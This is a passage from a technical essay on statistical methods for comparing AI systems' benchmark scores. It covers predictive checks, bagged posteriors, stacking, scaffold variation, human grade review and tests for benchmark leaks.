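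Adding a "no difference" candidate works here because the missing candidate is known. Yang and Zhu discuss the equivalent for family trees, which is to give some prior probability to a tree whose branches all split at once. They point out that such a tree may be biologically implausible and that the results become very sensitive to its prior probability. A "no difference" candidate also doesn't help against a biased grader. If the bias makes A win 60% of the discordant items, the candidate that predicts 60% fits best, and its high weight is justified as a description of the scores.

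### Predictive checks

A predictive check tests whether the winning candidate could plausibly have produced the observed data. The analyst simulates results from that candidate and looks at where the real result falls among the simulations. Unlike a posterior weight, the check can count against every candidate at once.

With 100 discordant items, a candidate that predicts a 60% share for A implies between 50 and 69 wins for A in about 95% of data sets. This candidate beats its 40% rival only when A wins at least 51 items, so if the true share is 50%, the check will hardly ever reject a misleading winner. It rejects the winner about 56% of the time with 200 discordant items, and about 99% of the time with 500.

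The posterior weight hides this growing mismatch because it cannot exceed one. A split of 262 to 238 gives "A wins 60%" a weight of 0.9999. But a system with a true win rate of 60% would win 300 of the 500 on average, and 262 is about 3.5 standard deviations below that. Evaluators should therefore compare the observed log Bayes factor or the raw count, not just the posterior weight, with its simulated distribution.

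*Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* gives a real example of this difference. In its analysis of the horsefly family, the parameter estimates were well calibrated on data simulated from the model itself, but a predictive check against the posterior trees then showed that the model of the trees' shape was misspecified. A model confusion matrix resembles the calibration test because it also uses only simulated data.

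A candidate model whose share of wins is a free parameter can match any total, so checking the total will not reveal clustered items, but checking the spread of wins between groups will. For a score table, useful quantities to check include the number of items that every system fails and the correlation between related systems. None of these checks would reveal a grader that consistently favours one system on all kinds of items.

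Schmitt, Radev and Bürkner (2022), in *Meta-Uncertainty in Bayesian Model Comparison*, combine simulated and observed results in another way. They predict the weights that a new data set would give by averaging the columns of the confusion matrix, using the observed weights. For the 54 to 46 split, the predicted weight of "A wins 60%" is

0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.03 ≈ 0.93.

If the true share is 50%, the average on new data is 0.50. The prediction makes a confident weight slightly less confident, but it still assumes a closed set. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) notes that it is still unclear whether the approach can reliably tell closed sets from open ones.

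Some hydrologists added the observed data to the matrix as an extra candidate, but this doesn't help when the data are passes and fails. That extra candidate would always win because it predicts the observed results with certainty, while even the correct candidate gives any particular sequence of 100 passes and fails a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰.

### Bagged posteriors

*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) resamples the data many times, calculates the posterior weights for each resample and averages them. About 100 full-size resamples were enough in its applications. For the 54 to 46 split, some resamples favour the 40% candidate, so averaging lowers the weight of the 60% candidate from 0.96 to 0.77.

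Huggins and Miller proved that when two distinct candidates are equally wrong, the ordinary weight of each goes to 0 or 1 at random as the amount of data grows without limit. With full-size resamples, the bagged weight is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1, so one of the wrong candidates still gets over 95% of the weight in 10% of data sets. If the resamples shrink toward zero as a share of the data, but not too quickly, the bagged weight settles at one half. They suggest a default of N^0.95 observations per resample, which is 79 for a data set of 100. When one of the candidates is correct, bagging makes the result slightly less decisive, which is a small drawback for an evaluator who doubts the candidates.

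Bagging shows whether a ranking depends on which items happened to be in the benchmark, but not whether the items or the grader are biased, because every resample has the same biases. Its theory also assumes independent data, so an analyst with clustered items would need to resample whole clusters.

Huggins and Miller also offer a mismatch index, which compares the spread of ordinary and bagged estimates of a parameter. If the model is well specified, the bagged variance should be twice the ordinary variance. But when the only free parameter is one system's share of wins and the analyst resamples items one at a time, the bagged variance is about twice the ordinary variance whether or not the items are clustered. An index that shows no mismatch is therefore uninformative in the simplest comparison of two AI systems, although the index could be useful for richer measurement models.

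### Stacking

Stacking chooses weights for a different purpose. It looks for the mixture of candidates that best predicts each observation from all the others. Yao and colleagues choose the weights wₖ that maximize

Σ log Σ wₖ × P(observation i | the other observations, candidate k),

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over candidates. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one.

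In the 40/60 example, the mixture predicts that A wins a share of 0.4 + 0.2w, where w is the weight of the 60% candidate. This matches the observed 54% when w is 0.70. If the true share is 50%, w approaches 0.5 as data accumulate, and the mixture predicts the correct share although neither candidate does.

Stacking is a good choice for predicting scores but a poor replacement for posterior weights in the confusion matrix, because a stacking weight of 0.70 does not mean the candidate has a 70% probability of being true. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) says that methods based on predictions after fitting depend less on the priors but may fail to identify the true candidate even with unlimited data. A 2024 blog post on the work of Oelrich and colleagues says that stacking and similar methods seem to work much better than Bayesian averaging when the candidates are discrete.

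Stacking is also limited to averaging its candidates' predictions. If A really wins 65% of the time, the 60% candidate gets all the weight and the mixture still predicts 60%. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) notes more generally that a mixture cannot reproduce every possible true distribution. And because stacking weights are chosen to predict the recorded results, the mixture will also predict a biased grader's errors.

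### Changing the set-up, reviewing the grades and writing new items

Finding a shared bias requires information from outside the original results. If the bias may come from the scaffold, the evaluator can run both systems in several scaffolds. In a reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with 17 networks and six scaffolds, Messing estimated that the fit between a particular network and scaffold shifts a score by a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The difference between two networks in one scaffold therefore has an additional standard deviation of √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points, and running more tasks does not reduce it. Averaging over six scaffolds reduces it to about 2 points. When Messing included this variation, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs of networks adjacent in the ranking, whereas the published intervals did not overlap for four of those pairs.

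An analyst can add the same variation to the confusion matrix by drawing a random shift for each synthetic data set and accounting for it when computing the evidence. A two-point lead in a single harness would then rarely be decisive. Adding the shift brings the candidate models closer to the real process, but only for sources of variation that someone has measured.

Human review can reveal a biased grader, but detecting small differences takes many reviews. Suppose reviewers would accept 50% of A's passing patches and 60% of B's. Detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 380 reviews per system if the patches are independent. METR's maintainers judged between 30 and 63 passing patches from each system, which was enough to establish the large average gap between tests and maintainers but too few to rank closely matched systems. Reviewers also have to apply the standard the user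 cares about, and METR's baseline of 68% shows how much their judgements vary.

The most direct test for leaks is to compare A's lead over B on the public items with its lead on new private items. If the lead is much smaller on the private items, a leak is a likely explanation, provided that the new items are similar in kind and difficulty. If the systems disagree on 8% of the items, the evaluator needs about 1,400 items in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point advantage from a leak. With fifty private items, the evaluator could detect only a very large leak. New items also have new answer keys, so they can expose errors in the old keys, but if the evaluator uses the same grader and scaffold for both sets, their biases will appear in both.
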